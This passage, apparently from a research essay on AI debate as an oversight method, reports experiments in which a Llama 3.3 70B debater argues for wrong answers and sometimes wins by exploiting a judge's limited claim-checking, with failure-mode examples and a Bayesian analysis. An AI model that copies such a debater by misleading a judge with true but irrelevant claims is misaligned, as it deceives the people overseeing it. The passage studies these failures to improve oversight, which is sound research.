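The official can look up the date but can't assess the chemistry, so she may let the date decide the debate. An informal experiment with AI judges suggests that limited checking can cause this kind of mistake. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could read descriptions of these worlds, but the judge could only ask another model whether the text supported particular claims.

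When the judge was another copy of the same model and couldn't ask questions, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of the time. It won 8.8% of the time when the judge could ask one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It never won with 20 questions, although that test covered only 39 debates. A smaller judge did worse throughout, and the dishonest debater's win rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

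About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the checking model marked a true, or nearly true, claim by the honest debater as false. In one case, the honest debater said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but when the judge checked whether the text stated that the government had paid "without dispute", the result was "no". Those two words were at most a slip, but the failed check undermined the honest debater's case. The checking model was partly at fault, because the correct result was that the text didn't address the point.

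The smaller judge more often made the opposite mistake. In about 80% of its new errors, it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and concluded that that debater had the better argument.

Confirming one claim should barely raise a judge's confidence that a debater is honest, because most of what a dishonest debater says is also true. Suppose 95% of an honest debater's claims pass a check and 85% of a dishonest debater's do. A judge who starts out 50% confident that a debater is honest should be 53% confident after one claim passes. If one claim fails instead, she should be 25% confident, as long as she picked the claim at random and the check is reliable. If the check also wrongly fails 10% of true claims, the same failure should leave her about 38% confident.

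People may make the same mistakes, but the evidence from human judges is mixed. In the detective debates, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this advantage came from one mystery about a stolen necklace, in which marks left by a shoe heel pointed to the culprit. In that mystery, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for those who didn't. In the easiest mystery, judges who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest. Physical evidence helped when it was relevant to the answer, but the judges had no general rule for recognizing when it was.

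None of these experiments added an irrelevant error to one debater's case while leaving everything else unchanged. Researchers could do this by showing some judges Model A's case with the correct date and others the same case with the wrong date and Model B's correction. But one error may change few verdicts. If it reduced the share of judges who side with Model A from 60% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,500 judges for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could probably use fewer judges if they asked for a probability instead of a verdict, because a judge may lose some confidence in Model A's conclusion and still decide that the additive causes rust.
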